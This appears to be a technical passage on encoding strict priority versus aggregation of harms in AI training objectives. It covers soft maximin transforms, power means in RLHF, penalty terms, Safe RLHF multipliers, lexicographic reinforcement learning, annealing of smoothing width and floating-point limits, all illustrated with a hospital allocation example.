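Researchers have compared concave transforms with strict priority in trained agents, although the transforms combined an agent's objectives rather than people's claims. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, gave agents a task and a separate penalty for side effects. They sought a soft version of maximin, the rule of improving whichever objective is doing worst.

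They tested several transforms, all equal to zero at x = 0:

- ELA, 1 − exp(−x), is a Kolm-Pollak transform with β = 1, shifted up by 1.
- SFELLA uses the same formula for negative values but ln(x + 1) for positive ones, so it has no upper bound.
- LELA, x + 1 − exp(−x), approaches a straight line for large gains.
- SEBA leaves the task score unchanged and squares the side-effect penalty.

The main competing method was a thresholded lexicographic agent developed by Peter Vamplew and colleagues. It strictly prioritizes avoiding side effects until it meets a threshold, and only then pursues the task.

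The agents learned in four small grid worlds. In two, they had to deliver bottles that they sometimes dropped, and in one of these the dropped bottles broke. In Sokoban, they had to move a box out of the way without pushing it irreversibly into a corner. In Doors, the best route led through doors that the agents were supposed to close behind them. The researchers scored each agent on a measure hidden from it that subtracted heavy penalties for damage left at the end. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every test 100 times.

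| Environment | SFELLA, during learning | Lexicographic, during learning | SFELLA, after learning | Lexicographic, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 43.64 | 43.63 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | 4.36 | 40.00 |

SFELLA learned faster in three of the four environments. The lexicographic agent sometimes stalled in the breakable bottles task because its exploratory moves made every way of finishing look too risky. According to the paper's abstract, SFELLA reached the same optimal performance after learning, but the Sokoban scores contradict this.

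Multiplying the side-effect penalty by ten raised SFELLA's final Sokoban score to 40. Under its exponential formula, this scaling increases the loss for a one-unit penalty from 1.7 to about 22,000. This fits the earlier point about units, since a transform of this type protects an objective only if the designer has scaled it suitably. The lexicographic agent also depended on scale and failed in Sokoban when the penalty was ten times smaller.

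A further test supports the case for smoothness. Smith and colleagues rounded the side-effect values before applying SFELLA, which turned its curve into steps. With breakable bottles, the score during learning fell from about 6.5 to 4.1 when they rounded to the nearest whole unit, and to 1.4 when they rounded to the nearest hundred.

The benefit also depended on where they applied the transform. The main experiments applied it to the agent's estimates of total future reward. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021), an earlier version of the work, also tested transforming each reward as it arrived. With this change, SFELLA lost its advantage with breakable bottles and did much worse than the lexicographic agent in Doors.

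In another experiment, agents had to balance food and drink and could also collect gold. When each step on the gold tile was worth 1.6, SFELLA, which has no upper bound, collected about 413 more gold over the last 5,000 steps than an agent with a bounded exponential transform, and slightly less food and drink. The researchers consider this responsiveness to gold an advantage. By Nojoumian's argument, it would be a disadvantage if the objectives stood for different people, because an unbounded transform lets a large enough gain for one person justify any loss to another.

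### Power means in language-model training

Recent work on language models mostly uses a relative of the Atkinson transform called the power mean. It raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. For a fixed group of people with positive well-being, it ranks outcomes the same way as an Atkinson transform with γ = 1 − p. The ordinary average has p = 1, the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0, and as p falls towards minus infinity only the lowest score matters. The first table in this section therefore also applies to power means.

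*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) calls the harm counterpart of welfare "malfare" and shows that minimising it is generally not equivalent to maximising welfare with the losses turned into gains. With the running severities, minimising the sum of s² treats a million headaches as equal to one death. If the designer instead defines well-being as 1 − s and maximises the geometric mean, a single death makes the mean zero, so the objective cannot distinguish one death from two.

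In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model learns to produce responses that score well on reward models fitted to people's preferences. When there are several reward models, developers usually add their scores. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) replaces the sum with a power mean whose exponent p is no greater than 1. Optimising this directly would mean retraining whenever p changes. The paper instead defines a target set of score combinations whose power mean is high enough, and repeatedly moves the model's expected scores towards it. Each move needs only an ordinary weighted sum, and developers can approximate the best model for a weighted sum by combining models already trained separately on each objective.

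Xiong and Singh apply the power mean to expected scores. If the scores measured people's well-being, this would give far too little weight to small risks of severe harm. Someone at 100 who faces a 1% risk of falling to 1 has an expected well-being of 99.01. At γ = 2, transforming that expectation gives a loss of 0.0001, while transforming the two possible outcomes and then averaging gives 0.0099, or 99 times as much. The designer therefore has to specify whether to transform or average first, along with γ.

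Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tested a transform closer to the ones above. Above a threshold, the transform applies an Atkinson curve, so further gains count for less and less. Below the threshold, it multiplies the shortfall by a constant penalty factor. They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on the sum of a helpfulness score and a transformed harmlessness score, and compared it with a model trained on the sum of the untransformed scores. With a larger language model as judge and ties excluded, the model trained with the transform won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

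The best settings were γ = 1 and a penalty factor of 2. Removing the curve above the threshold changed the results only slightly, but removing the extra penalty below it severely reduced helpfulness, because the model often avoided answering. Most of the improvement thus came from doubling the weight of low scores, which gives them much less priority than any anti-aggregative verdict requires.

Other projects use similar formulas. *GTAlign* (2025) multiplies a measure of the user's welfare by one of the model's, each raised to a power, and reports an average welfare improvement of 7.2%. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes building geometric-mean or worst-off objectives into reward models to make them fairer between groups. During training, *APPA* (2026) gives more weight to groups whose preferences the model has served poorly. Its rule contains a threshold,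 which is not a problem because reinforcement learning does not need the slope of the reward. These projects each combine only a handful of objectives or groups, so none tests what happens when millions of small harms are weighed against one grave harm.

Choosing p or γ remains a moral decision. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes two ways to inform it. One is to learn the aggregation rule from past decisions. The other is to build a small portfolio of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for each of a wide range of rules, so that people can compare the results before committing to a rule. For the running example, the portfolio could include policies for γ = 0, 1 and 2, each labelled with how many lost limbs, or how many headaches, it treats as equal to a death.

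## Penalty terms and barriers for strict priority

A penalty term worsens the objective's value when anyone falls past a limit. This approximates a rule that gives one thing strict priority, so penalty terms suit a lexical threshold better than a relevance cutoff. How well they work depends on the shape of the penalty near the limit and on how many people would gain from a breach.

### Why strict priority has no single score

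Suppose an allocator must minimise severe harm, x, and may consider minor benefits, y, only to break ties. If both vary continuously, no function can reproduce this ranking by assigning each outcome a single number. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classic example.

1. At each level of x, an outcome with y = 1 must score higher than one with y = 0. The two scores mark out an interval.
2. Every outcome with less severe harm must score above every outcome with more, so the intervals for different levels of x cannot overlap.
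3. Each interval contains at least one fraction, and intervals that don't overlap contain different fractions.
4. Mathematicians can list all the fractions one after another, but not all the levels of x. There are therefore too few fractions to go round.

Allowing the function to jump does not help, because the proof never assumes that it is smooth.

When the set of options is finite, a large enough penalty weight λ reproduces strict priority. Let R be the largest difference in minor benefits between any two options, and δ the smallest nonzero difference in severe harm. Scoring each option by y − λx, where y is its minor benefit and x its severe harm, gives the strict ranking whenever λ is greater than R/δ. If the severe harm is a number of deaths and the minor harms are at most 8.6 billion headaches of severity 0.001, then δ is at least 1 and R is at most 8.6 million, so any λ above 8.6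 million is enough.

Weights this large cause rounding errors. Once a total reaches 8.6 million, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can store only whole numbers, so if one person dies, preventing 400 headaches leaves the score unchanged. Risk requires even larger weights. If two options differ by a one-in-a-million chance of a death, δ falls to a millionth and λ has to exceed 8.6 trillion.

### One problem, four penalties

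To see how the usual penalties behave, suppose a hospital system can divert care from one patient to other people. Let x be the severity of the patient's resulting claim, where 1 is death and negative values mean the patient has care to spare. Each unit of x gives the others one unit of benefit. Strict priority for the patient requires x ≤ 0, so the best permitted choice is x = 0. Each method below replaces that limit with an extra term of strength λ or μ.

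A quadratic penalty subtracts λx² from the objective when the patient's remaining claim, x, is positive. The system then maximises x − λx², which peaks at x = 1/(2λ). At λ = 10, the patient is left with a claim of 0.05, the severity of a broken finger. A larger λ makes the remaining claim smaller, but no finite λ reduces it to zero.

A kinked penalty subtracts λ · max(0, x) from the objective. Beyond the limit at x = 0, each extra unit of x adds 1 to the objective and subtracts λ, so the best value of x is exactly 0 when λ exceeds 1. The objective has no slope at the kink, but training still works. Suppose each training step moves x by 0.01 times the slope, with λ = 10. A step from below the limit raises x by 0.01, and a step from beyond it lowers x by 0.09. The system therefore slightly exceeds the limit about one step in ten, and settles at 0 only if the designer shrinks the steps as training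 proceeds.

The softplus function rounds off the kink. It replaces max(0, x) with τ · ln(1 + exp(x/τ)), where τ sets the width of the bend. The optimum moves to

x = −τ · ln(λ − 1).

This is positive when λ is between 1 and 2, 0 at λ = 2, and negative above that. The threshold doubles because the softplus has half its full slope at the limit. At λ = 10 and τ = 0.01, the optimum is −0.022, so the system gives the patient slightly more than they need.

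A logarithmic barrier adds μ · ln(−x) to the benefit. This term falls towards minus infinity as x approaches 0 from below and is undefined at or above 0. The optimum is x = −μ, which is always on the safe side of the limit and moves closer to it as μ decreases.

### Why a smooth penalty usually misses the limit

The quadratic result holds for any smooth penalty that is zero for all permitted choices. If the limit makes a difference, the system would still gain by going past it from the best permitted choice. A smooth penalty that is zero up to the limit also has zero slope at the limit, so it does not offset that gain at that point, and the optimum violates the limit.

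In optimisation, a penalty is exact if some finite λ gives the same optimum as enforcing the limit itself. The kinked penalty is exact because its slope jumps from 0 to λ at the limit, so λ only has to exceed the slope of the benefit there. The softplus and the barrier instead avoid a breach by penalising permitted choices close to the limit.

Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, replace a strict ordering with a penalty outside ethics, in training networks that combine several sensors. The ordering puts the worst-performing sensor channel first. Their single objective is the overall loss plus λ times the largest gap between any channel's loss and the lowest loss that channel could achieve. They claim only approximate equivalence with the strict ordering, as expected from the general result, because a smooth loss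 is flat at its minimum and a small move away from a channel's optimum barely raises its loss.

### When more people gain from the breach

So far the other people have gained one unit in total for each unit of x. If N people each gain b, the total gain is N · b. The table shows where the optimum moves when λ = 10 and both τ and μ are 0.01.

| Penalty | N · b = 1 | N · b = 5 | N · b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
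| Quadratic | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 (death) |
| Kinked | 0 | 0 | As large as possible |
| Softplus | −0.022 | 0 | As large as possible |
| Logarithmic barrier | −0.01 | −0.002 | −0.0005 |

The kinked penalty protects the patient completely until N · b exceeds λ, after which the system lets the patient die. If each of the others avoids one headache when x reaches 1, b is 0.001, so at λ = 10 the patient dies once there are more than 10,000 others. The critical number for headaches is 1,000λ, so a fixed penalty, however large, is still fully aggregative.

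Raising the penalty λ to 8.6 million prevents headaches for everyone alive from outweighing the patient's claim. But the penalty also applies against more serious claims, so it would now take about 29 million lost limbs to equal one death. This violates the first verdict in the specification for any realistic number of people. The designer can avoid this by applying the same λ to every claim above the relevance cutoff, which keeps the ordinary exchange rate of 3.3 limbs to one death. The result is λ times the earlier sigmoidal objective with a floor of 1/λ, or 1.16 × 10⁻⁷.

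Only the barrier protects the patient from a crowd of any size, since its optimum is −μ/(N · b), which never reaches 0. It has three drawbacks:

- It protects the patient from any number of lost limbs as well as from headaches.
- It needs a safe starting point. If the patient is already past the limit, or nobody can save them, the objective has no value at all.
- The margin shrinks as the crowd grows. With 8.6 billion headaches at stake it is about a billionth of a death, and a training step only slightly too large would cross the limit.

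### Multipliers that adjust during training

A designer who cannot predict N · b can let the training process find λ. This method comes from the theory of Lagrange multipliers. It raises λ when the system breaches the limit and lowers it, but never below 0, when the system is within the limit. The penalty needs no kink because λ adjusts. In the hospital example, the balance point is λ = N · b, so an adaptive multiplier can protect the patient even when the crowd is large enough to outweigh a fixed penalty.

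At the balance point the benefit and the penalty cancel, so the objective is flat and doesn't push x back to 0. If x and λ adjust at the same speed in very small steps, they circle the balance point indefinitely, and x exceeds the limit about half the time even though its average is 0. Real objectives usually contain other terms that dampen the cycle, but meeting a limit on average over training is weaker than meeting it at the end.

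Once λ has risen to 8.6 million to stop a crowd's headaches from outweighing the patient's harm, a rise of one millionth in the patient's severity counts for 8.6, more than 28 lost limbs. If no available choice satisfies the limit, perhaps because nobody can save the patient, λ keeps rising without end, and harms to everyone else eventually have almost no influence on the objective. The designer can stop this by capping λ, but the result is again a fixed penalty with a finite critical number.

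### Constrained training of language models

Developers of language models have tested adaptive multipliers on the related problem of making a model as helpful as possible while keeping its answers harmless. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version.

1. Crowdworkers label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They also rank pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
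2. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, which gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.
3. The language model trains to maximise reward while keeping cost at or below zero.
4. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating λ, which follows a moving average of recent costs.

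The researchers ran the process three times on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. They also collected new adversarial prompts between rounds, so the drop was not due to the multiplier alone. Their comparison with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, isolates the multiplier's effect better. The extreme weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive multiplier when GPT-4 judged the answers.

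*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to multimodal models, multiplies λ by exp(αλJ) at each update, where J is the average excess cost and α sets the speed. A breach of a given size therefore raises λ faster when λ is already high. *Safe RLHF-V* also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ to keep its scale stable, so at λ = 99 helpfulness has 1% of the total weight.

#### Harmless answers that pay for harmful ones

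Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to satisfy the limit, but that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they required only the average cost to satisfy it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model passes even though the second answer is harmful.

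An average limit thus reintroduces the aggregation that strict priority was supposed to exclude. In the hospital example, 1,000 patients who each have 0.001 of care to spare would offset one patient's death.

Peng and colleagues apply the kink to each answer before averaging. The two costs become 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5 and the model fails. Their method trains on the reward alone for harmless answers and adds the penalty for harmful ones. They tested it on a model whose average cost already met the limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make the model any safer, while training with the new limit reduced the number of unsafe answers.

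Because their formulation counts harmless answers as 0 instead of a negative number, the average can never fall below the limit. In principle, the adaptive multiplier λ then never decreases, and it keeps rising as long as even one kind of harmful answer persists.

#### A fixed penalty with a guarantee

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) returns to a fixed kinked penalty. It proves that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. The system breaches the limit only if the extra reward at least equals the penalty, so λ times the breach cannot exceed the largest possible gain in reward. That gain is R if rewards range from 0 to R, and 2R if they can be as low as −R.

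This guarantee is weaker than exactness because λ has to grow without bound as ε approaches zero. It also depends on the reward having a maximum. If the reward adds up benefits to N people, its maximum grows with N, which is the aggregative failure again. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ and never calculate R, so their experiments support the method but don't test the guarantee. Human evaluators preferred the method's answers in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

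Unlike Peng and colleagues, who apply the kink before averaging, Pandit and colleagues apply it after, so harmless answers can still compensate for harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the limit holds only on average, but argue that enforcing it for every answer would make training brittle.

Every strong penalty is also vulnerable to errors in the harm estimate. The cost model from Safe RLHF reacts to alarming words, and it gave a harm score of 0.80 to an answer that only advised calling a locksmith. A mistake like this makes the system slightly less useful under a mild penalty, but under strict priority it outweighs every benefit. An allocation system with strict priority would therefore need much more accurate severity estimates near the limit than elsewhere.

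*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace the average limit in other ways. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of their mean. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model produces an answer. That could let a designer revise an exchange rate without retraining, but the rate remains finite.

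### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

All these methods need a limit chosen in advance. Lexicographic reinforcement learning instead maximizes the first objective, then improves the second without making the first worse. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) develop two versions in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

In the value-based version, the agent separately estimates each action's future reward for each objective. It first discards actions whose estimate for the top objective is more than a small tolerance below the best. It then applies the same test to the remaining actions for each lower-priority objective in turn, and picks at random from those left.

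The policy-based version uses gradient steps to train on the first objective and records the level reached. It then trains on the second, with an adaptive multiplier that rises whenever the first falls more than a small tolerance below the recorded level. The algorithm can also train on all the objectives at once, instead of in stages, by giving each a different learning rate. Strict priority provides no single score to optimize, so each step follows a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients, with weights that change during training.

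The limit is what the agent has shown it can achieve, so a patient whom nobody can save does not drive the multiplier to infinity. This is an advantage over a limit fixed in advance.

The tolerance, however, departs slightly from strict priority in the opposite direction from a penalty. Below the tolerance, the agent ignores severe harm and will accept it for the slightest minor benefit. The value-based version converges to the strict ordering only if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions, which designers generally cannot know beforehand. With a larger tolerance, the loss on the first objective can reach the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor applied to each later step. At γ = 0.99, even a tolerance of 0.001 permits a total loss of 0.1, which is enough to count as a relevant claim in the running example.

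Skalse and colleagues compared three of their algorithms with other constrained methods in environments that had both a reward and a safety cost.

| Task | Result for the lexicographic agents |
|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart without leaving a safe area | All three learned quite safe behaviour, and the value-based one earned the most reward among the safer agents |
| Cross a grid with unsafe squares | The value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward, while the two policy-based agents matched most rivals on safety and earned the most reward |
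| Drive through a busy intersection | They incurred about the same collision cost as an agent acting at random, but still increased their reward |

The grid result shows that an agent that gives safety strict priority may never do anything useful. In the intersection, none of the algorithms learned to avoid collisions, and the lexicographic agents moved on to the second objective. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. A hospital system that failed this way could treat headaches efficiently after failing to learn how to keep people alive. The problem might not be visible in its total score, so an auditor would need to check the top objective separately.

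Tercan and Prabhu (2024) are more critical of existing methods. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, they describe these methods as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation does not apply to them. That equation, which most reinforcement learning relies on, lets an agent work out the value of an action from the values of the situations it leads to. They also report agents that never reach their goal, much like the lexicographic agent that stalled in the earlier bottle-carrying experiments. Skalse and colleagues do prove convergence, but their proofs assume a lot, as the condition on the tolerance shows. Tercan and Prabhu propose their own projection algorithm as a potential solution.

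### Compensation that rises without bound

A logarithmic barrier is a penalty that rises smoothly towards infinity as a variable approaches a limit. Some utilitarians have proposed that the badness of suffering has a similar shape. On their view, happiness can make up for mild suffering, but the amount required grows as the suffering gets worse and rises towards infinity as it approaches a certain intensity. Beyond that threshold, no amount of happiness is enough.

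The proposal's defenders argue mainly from what a perfectly rational and self-interested person would choose if they had to live through everyone's experiences. They think this person would accept a paper cut for a little happiness but would refuse 70 years of the worst possible torture, whatever came afterwards. They find a steep but gradual rise a more plausible link between these judgments than a sudden jump.

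In the running example, a penalty of s/(1 − s) has the right shape if the threshold is at death. A lost limb then equals 428 headaches, a harm of 0.9 equals about 9,000, and a harm of 0.99 equals about 99,000, but no number of headaches equals a death. The curve has no jump below the threshold, so gradient training can use it there, though the slope at 0.999 is a million.

As a version of partial aggregation, a barrier has the usual faults of a high lexical threshold. No number of lost limbs outweighs a death, and two deaths count as no worse than one unless the designer adds another rule for harms at or above the threshold.

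Critics have also questioned whether the threshold exists. The required compensation can grow without limit and still be finite for every harm, as it would if it rose with the square or the exponential of the suffering. So even if worse suffering always needs more compensation, it does not follow that some suffering is beyond compensation. An enormous but finite rate, such as trillions of years of bliss for one second of a cluster headache, would give the same answer as a threshold in every realistic case.

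The most damaging objection concerns suffering just below the threshold. Suppose one option is 70 years of suffering above the threshold, followed by a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives. The other option shortens the initial suffering by one hour, but the same number of human and pig lives are then full of suffering just below the threshold. The proposal favours the second option, because each of those lives has a finite penalty and the extra hour has an infinite one. Making the penalty rise gradually towards the threshold does not help, since a sum of finite penalties is still finite. With s/(1 − s), one death is likewise worse than a harm of 0.999 to every person on Earth.

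Defenders can reply that two states on either side of the threshold may feel radically different even if they are physically almost the same. Critics answer that such apparent jumps may come from the scale used to measure the states. For example, hot water becomes intolerable quite suddenly at around 40°C because heat receptors start to fire there, so a small change in temperature produces a large change in the signal that causes the pain. This objection has led at least one defender to doubt the proposal.

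Any infinite cost also creates a problem under risk. If a system minimises expected cost, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of crossing the threshold makes an option's expected cost infinite. Almost every real option carries some such chance, and the objective cannot rank the options that do. The natural fix is to compare options first by their probability of crossing the threshold, and to consider other costs only when those probabilities are equal. Some defenders of strict priority accept this, but critics point out that even a choice between chocolate and vanilla ice cream would then depend on which flavour carried less risk of extreme suffering. A designer can restore ordinary trade-offs by capping the cost, but enough headaches will then outweigh a death.

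## Training with a smoothed objective

The critical numbers worked out so far describe the objective, and a trained system matches them only if training gets close to the objective's optimum. A small transition width τ makes this difficult. The logistic weight needs τ = 0.0062 to keep a headache for everyone alive from outweighing one death, but a run that uses this width from the start gets almost no signal from small claims and can settle on a poor allocation. Designers often start with a wide transition instead and narrow it during training.

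### Narrowing the transition in stages

The table follows the logistic weight with θ = 0.1 through four stages. Marginal weight is the gradient that a claim supplies to training.

| τ | Marginal weight of a headache | Marginal weight of a broken finger | Headaches equal to one death | Broken fingers equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 8,200 | 74 |
| 0.02 | 0.0074 | 0.25 | 142,000 | 264 |
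| 0.01 | 0.000055 | 0.040 | 20 million | 3,000 |
| 0.0062 | 0.00000013 | 0.0028 | 8.6 billion | 64,000 |

The gradient from a headache shrinks by a factor of about 900,000 between the first stage and the last. That is appropriate when a death is at stake, but most decisions involve nothing so serious, and a system that starts training at 0.0062 learns almost nothing from them. Starting at 0.05 lets it learn how its choices affect minor ailments before their weight shrinks.

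Stopping training early leaves the critical numbers wrong. A run that ends at τ = 0.02 produces a system trained to let someone die to prevent 150,000 headaches. The training loss does not reveal this error, because reducing τ lowers the loss even if the system does not change. For example, 100 untreated broken fingers add 1.34 to the loss at τ = 0.05 but only 0.0016 at τ = 0.0062. Software that keeps the version with the lowest loss, or stops when the loss levels off, therefore has to compare versions at the same τ.

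A small example shows why the intermediate stages matter. A clinic has ten hours of care to divide between two patients. Without care, Ana's claim would be 0.3 and Ben's 0.15. An hour of care lowers Ana's claim by 0.012 if she receives it, or Ben's by 0.01 if he does. The untrained system gives Ana all ten hours, and training then adjusts the split.

| Values of τ | Ana's remaining claim | Ben's remaining claim | Cost at τ = 0.0062 |
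|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0062 throughout | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.330 |
| 0.05, then 0.0062 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.330 |
| 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.0062 | 0.257 | 0.086 | 0.265 |

At τ = 0.0062, both patients are well above the transition and have a marginal weight near 1. An hour achieves more for Ana, so the gradient leaves all the hours with her. At τ = 0.05, the transition is wide enough to raise both marginal weights, but the weighted benefit of an hour is still greater for Ana. At τ = 0.02, Ben's marginal weight rises to 1.45 and Ana's only to 1.14, so hours shift to Ben until his claim is below the cutoff. This lowers the objective but leaves Ana worse off. The objective is also lower under the hard rule, which gives no weight to Ben's claim once it is below 0.1.

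The result also depends on the starting point. If the untrained system had split the hours evenly, Ben would have started at the cutoff, and training at 0.0062 alone would have found the better allocation. *Natural Variational Annealing for Multimodal Optimization* (2025) reports finding no universal rule that guarantees a schedule is slow enough. It recommends starting with runs at a constant temperature, the equivalent of τ, and training for longer if adjusting the schedule does not make training stable.

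Measured gains from narrowing can be modest. *Differentiable Systematic Resampling for Variational Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) tested it on tracking a chaotic system, lowering τ from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first 300 of 500 passes through the data. Across ten runs, the average squared error was about 9% lower than with a fixed τ of 0.1, and the results varied less. *Smooth Operator* (2026), which rewards a model for numerical answers close to the truth, also sharpens its reward curve during training. A sharp curve gives almost no gradient for large early errors, while a gentle one does little to reduce the small errors that remain later.

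The designer also has to shorten the training steps as τ falls. *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs* (2020) notes that a sigmoid's second derivative grows with the square of its steepness, so it solves a sequence of increasingly sharp problems. Lowering τ from 0.05 to 0.0062 multiplies the second derivative of the weight by 65, so a step that was safe in the first stage can jump over the transition in the last.

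### Why sums of sigmoids have many local optima

Ana and Ben's case has two local optima, allocations that no small change improves. The number can grow very quickly with more patients. If 20 patients are above the cutoff and the clinic can bring only ten of them below it, there are 184,756 ways to choose the ten, many of which can be local optima.

Udell and Boyd study this class of problem in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* (2014). They call a function sigmoidal if it is convex, concave, or convex up to some point and concave beyond it. The reduction in a patient's cost is convex and then concave as care increases, because each additional hour achieves more than the last as the patient approaches the cutoff and less afterwards. In their experiments, the best solution typically either allocates enough to a case to cover the whole steep part of its curve or allocates nothing to it.

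The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size. The proof uses the function x(x − 1), which on the range from 0 to 1 reaches its maximum of zero only at the two ends. Maximising a sum of such functions therefore means looking for a solution in which every variable is 0 or 1, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

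Their own method, branch and bound, works as follows:

1. Replace each S-shaped curve with its concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below it. The resulting problem is easy, and its optimum is an upper bound on the true one.
2. Evaluate the original objective at that solution, which gives a lower bound.
3. Split the range of the variable with the largest gap between envelope and curve, and repeat both calculations in each part.
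4. Discard any part whose upper bound is below the best lower bound found so far, and stop when the remaining gap is small enough.

This can take exponentially many steps, but problems with few constraints are often much easier. In one example, dividing a bidder's budget among 36 goods required solving 17 easy problems. Udell and Boyd also bound the first solution's error using the number of linear constraints and the largest gaps between curve and envelope. At τ = 0.0062, the gap for any one patient is less than 0.08. If care lowers severity in proportion to the hours given and patients share a single budget, the first solution's total objective value is within 0.08 of the best possible, however many patients there are.

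That guarantee applies to choosing the hours directly, but not to training a neural network, whose parameters affect severities in much more complicated ways. The method is more useful for finding the best allocation in small test cases, so that an auditor can compare it with the trained system's allocation.

Gradient descent may still do well without a guarantee. In *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024) look for the ranking that disagrees least with a set of votes. They replace a step function, which counts each wrongly ordered pair as 1, with a logistic curve. In elections with five options, when one option beat every other head to head, gradient descent nearly always ranked it first. Branch and bound did so 66% of the time, because numerical instability often made it fail. With more than 500 options, gradient descent's success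 rate fell to 56%.

They also tried a convex loss, for which gradient descent is sure to approach the best score. But in one example with five voters, the ranking with the best score put the wrong option first. A designer who chooses a surrogate because it is easy to optimise also risks getting the wrong result from the best score.

### Hard values with soft gradients

Instead of training on smooth values, a designer can calculate every value with the hard rule and take only the gradient from the smooth version. This is called straight-through estimation. The software libraries by Paulus and colleagues implement it as

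F(x) = sg(f(x)) + f_τ(x) − sg(f_τ(x)),

where f is the hard function, f_τ is its smooth surrogate and sg is the stop-gradient instruction. The last two terms cancel, so F has the hard value, but the software differentiates only the middle term.

If the objective is separable, so that f is the whole loss for one person's claim and the objective sums these losses, this changes only the reported loss. The gradients are exactly those of the smooth objective.

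Training changes if the designer applies the formula only to the step function and then multiplies by severity. The marginal weight becomes H(s − θ) + s · w′(s), where the smooth version has w(s) instead of H(s − θ). At τ = 0.05, a headache's marginal weight falls from 0.12 to 0.002, which defeats the purpose of starting with a wide transition. Paulus and colleagues describe a general form of this problem, in which hard values multiply the gradient and can reduce it to zero. They fix it by applying the formula to the complete function.

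Hard values matter more when the system makes yes-or-no decisions, such as who gets the only operating theatre. A system trained on soft decisions can score well by giving two patients half an operation each. Training on hard decisions prevents this but may bias the gradient. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) measures this bias against the gradient of a fully soft calculation, because the hard rule's own gradient is zero almost everywhere.

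The bias can reverse the direction of training. *AAC* (2026), a paper on route-finding, gives an example with two options worth 2 and −1. The soft calculation mixes them in proportions p and 1 − p and takes the absolute value, |3p − 1|. At p = 0.4, its slope is +3. The hard calculation picks the second option because p is below one half, and the absolute value function has a negative slope at that option's value of −1. The straight-through gradient is therefore −3, so a step meant to increase the soft objective reduces it.

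*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) finds that the bias is low when the calculation after the hard choice is nearly linear. Adding up costs is linear, but capping total small harm or using a cutoff that depends on the strongest competing claim is not. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that lowering τ reduces the bias but makes the gradient noisier, and that the method still worked well in its applications.

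In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit in image-recognition networks made of logic gates. In ordinary training, each unit blends 16 possible gates, but the finished network must use one gate per unit, and the switch can reduce accuracy. Choosing a single gate during training, with some random noise, and using soft gradients cut this drop in accuracy by 98%. Networks also trained up to 4.5 times faster with the whole method, although the hard choice itself slowed learning slightly in a separate test. Temperatures above 1 or below 0.1 made learning much slower.

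A designer can also switch to hard decisions gradually. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) fixes each gate once the predicted effect of doing so on the network's task is small enough, instead of waiting until the network's confidence in that gate is high. An allocation system could similarly start by fixing the decisions that have little effect on anyone's relevant claim.

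### Small costs in 32-bit arithmetic

At τ = 0.0062, headaches added one at a time never change a 32-bit total that already includes a death (see the section on sigmoidal weights). Summing the headaches separately does not solve the problem. If a program adds them one at a time from zero, the total stops growing at about 0.002, after some 17 million headaches, so it never reaches the weight of a death.

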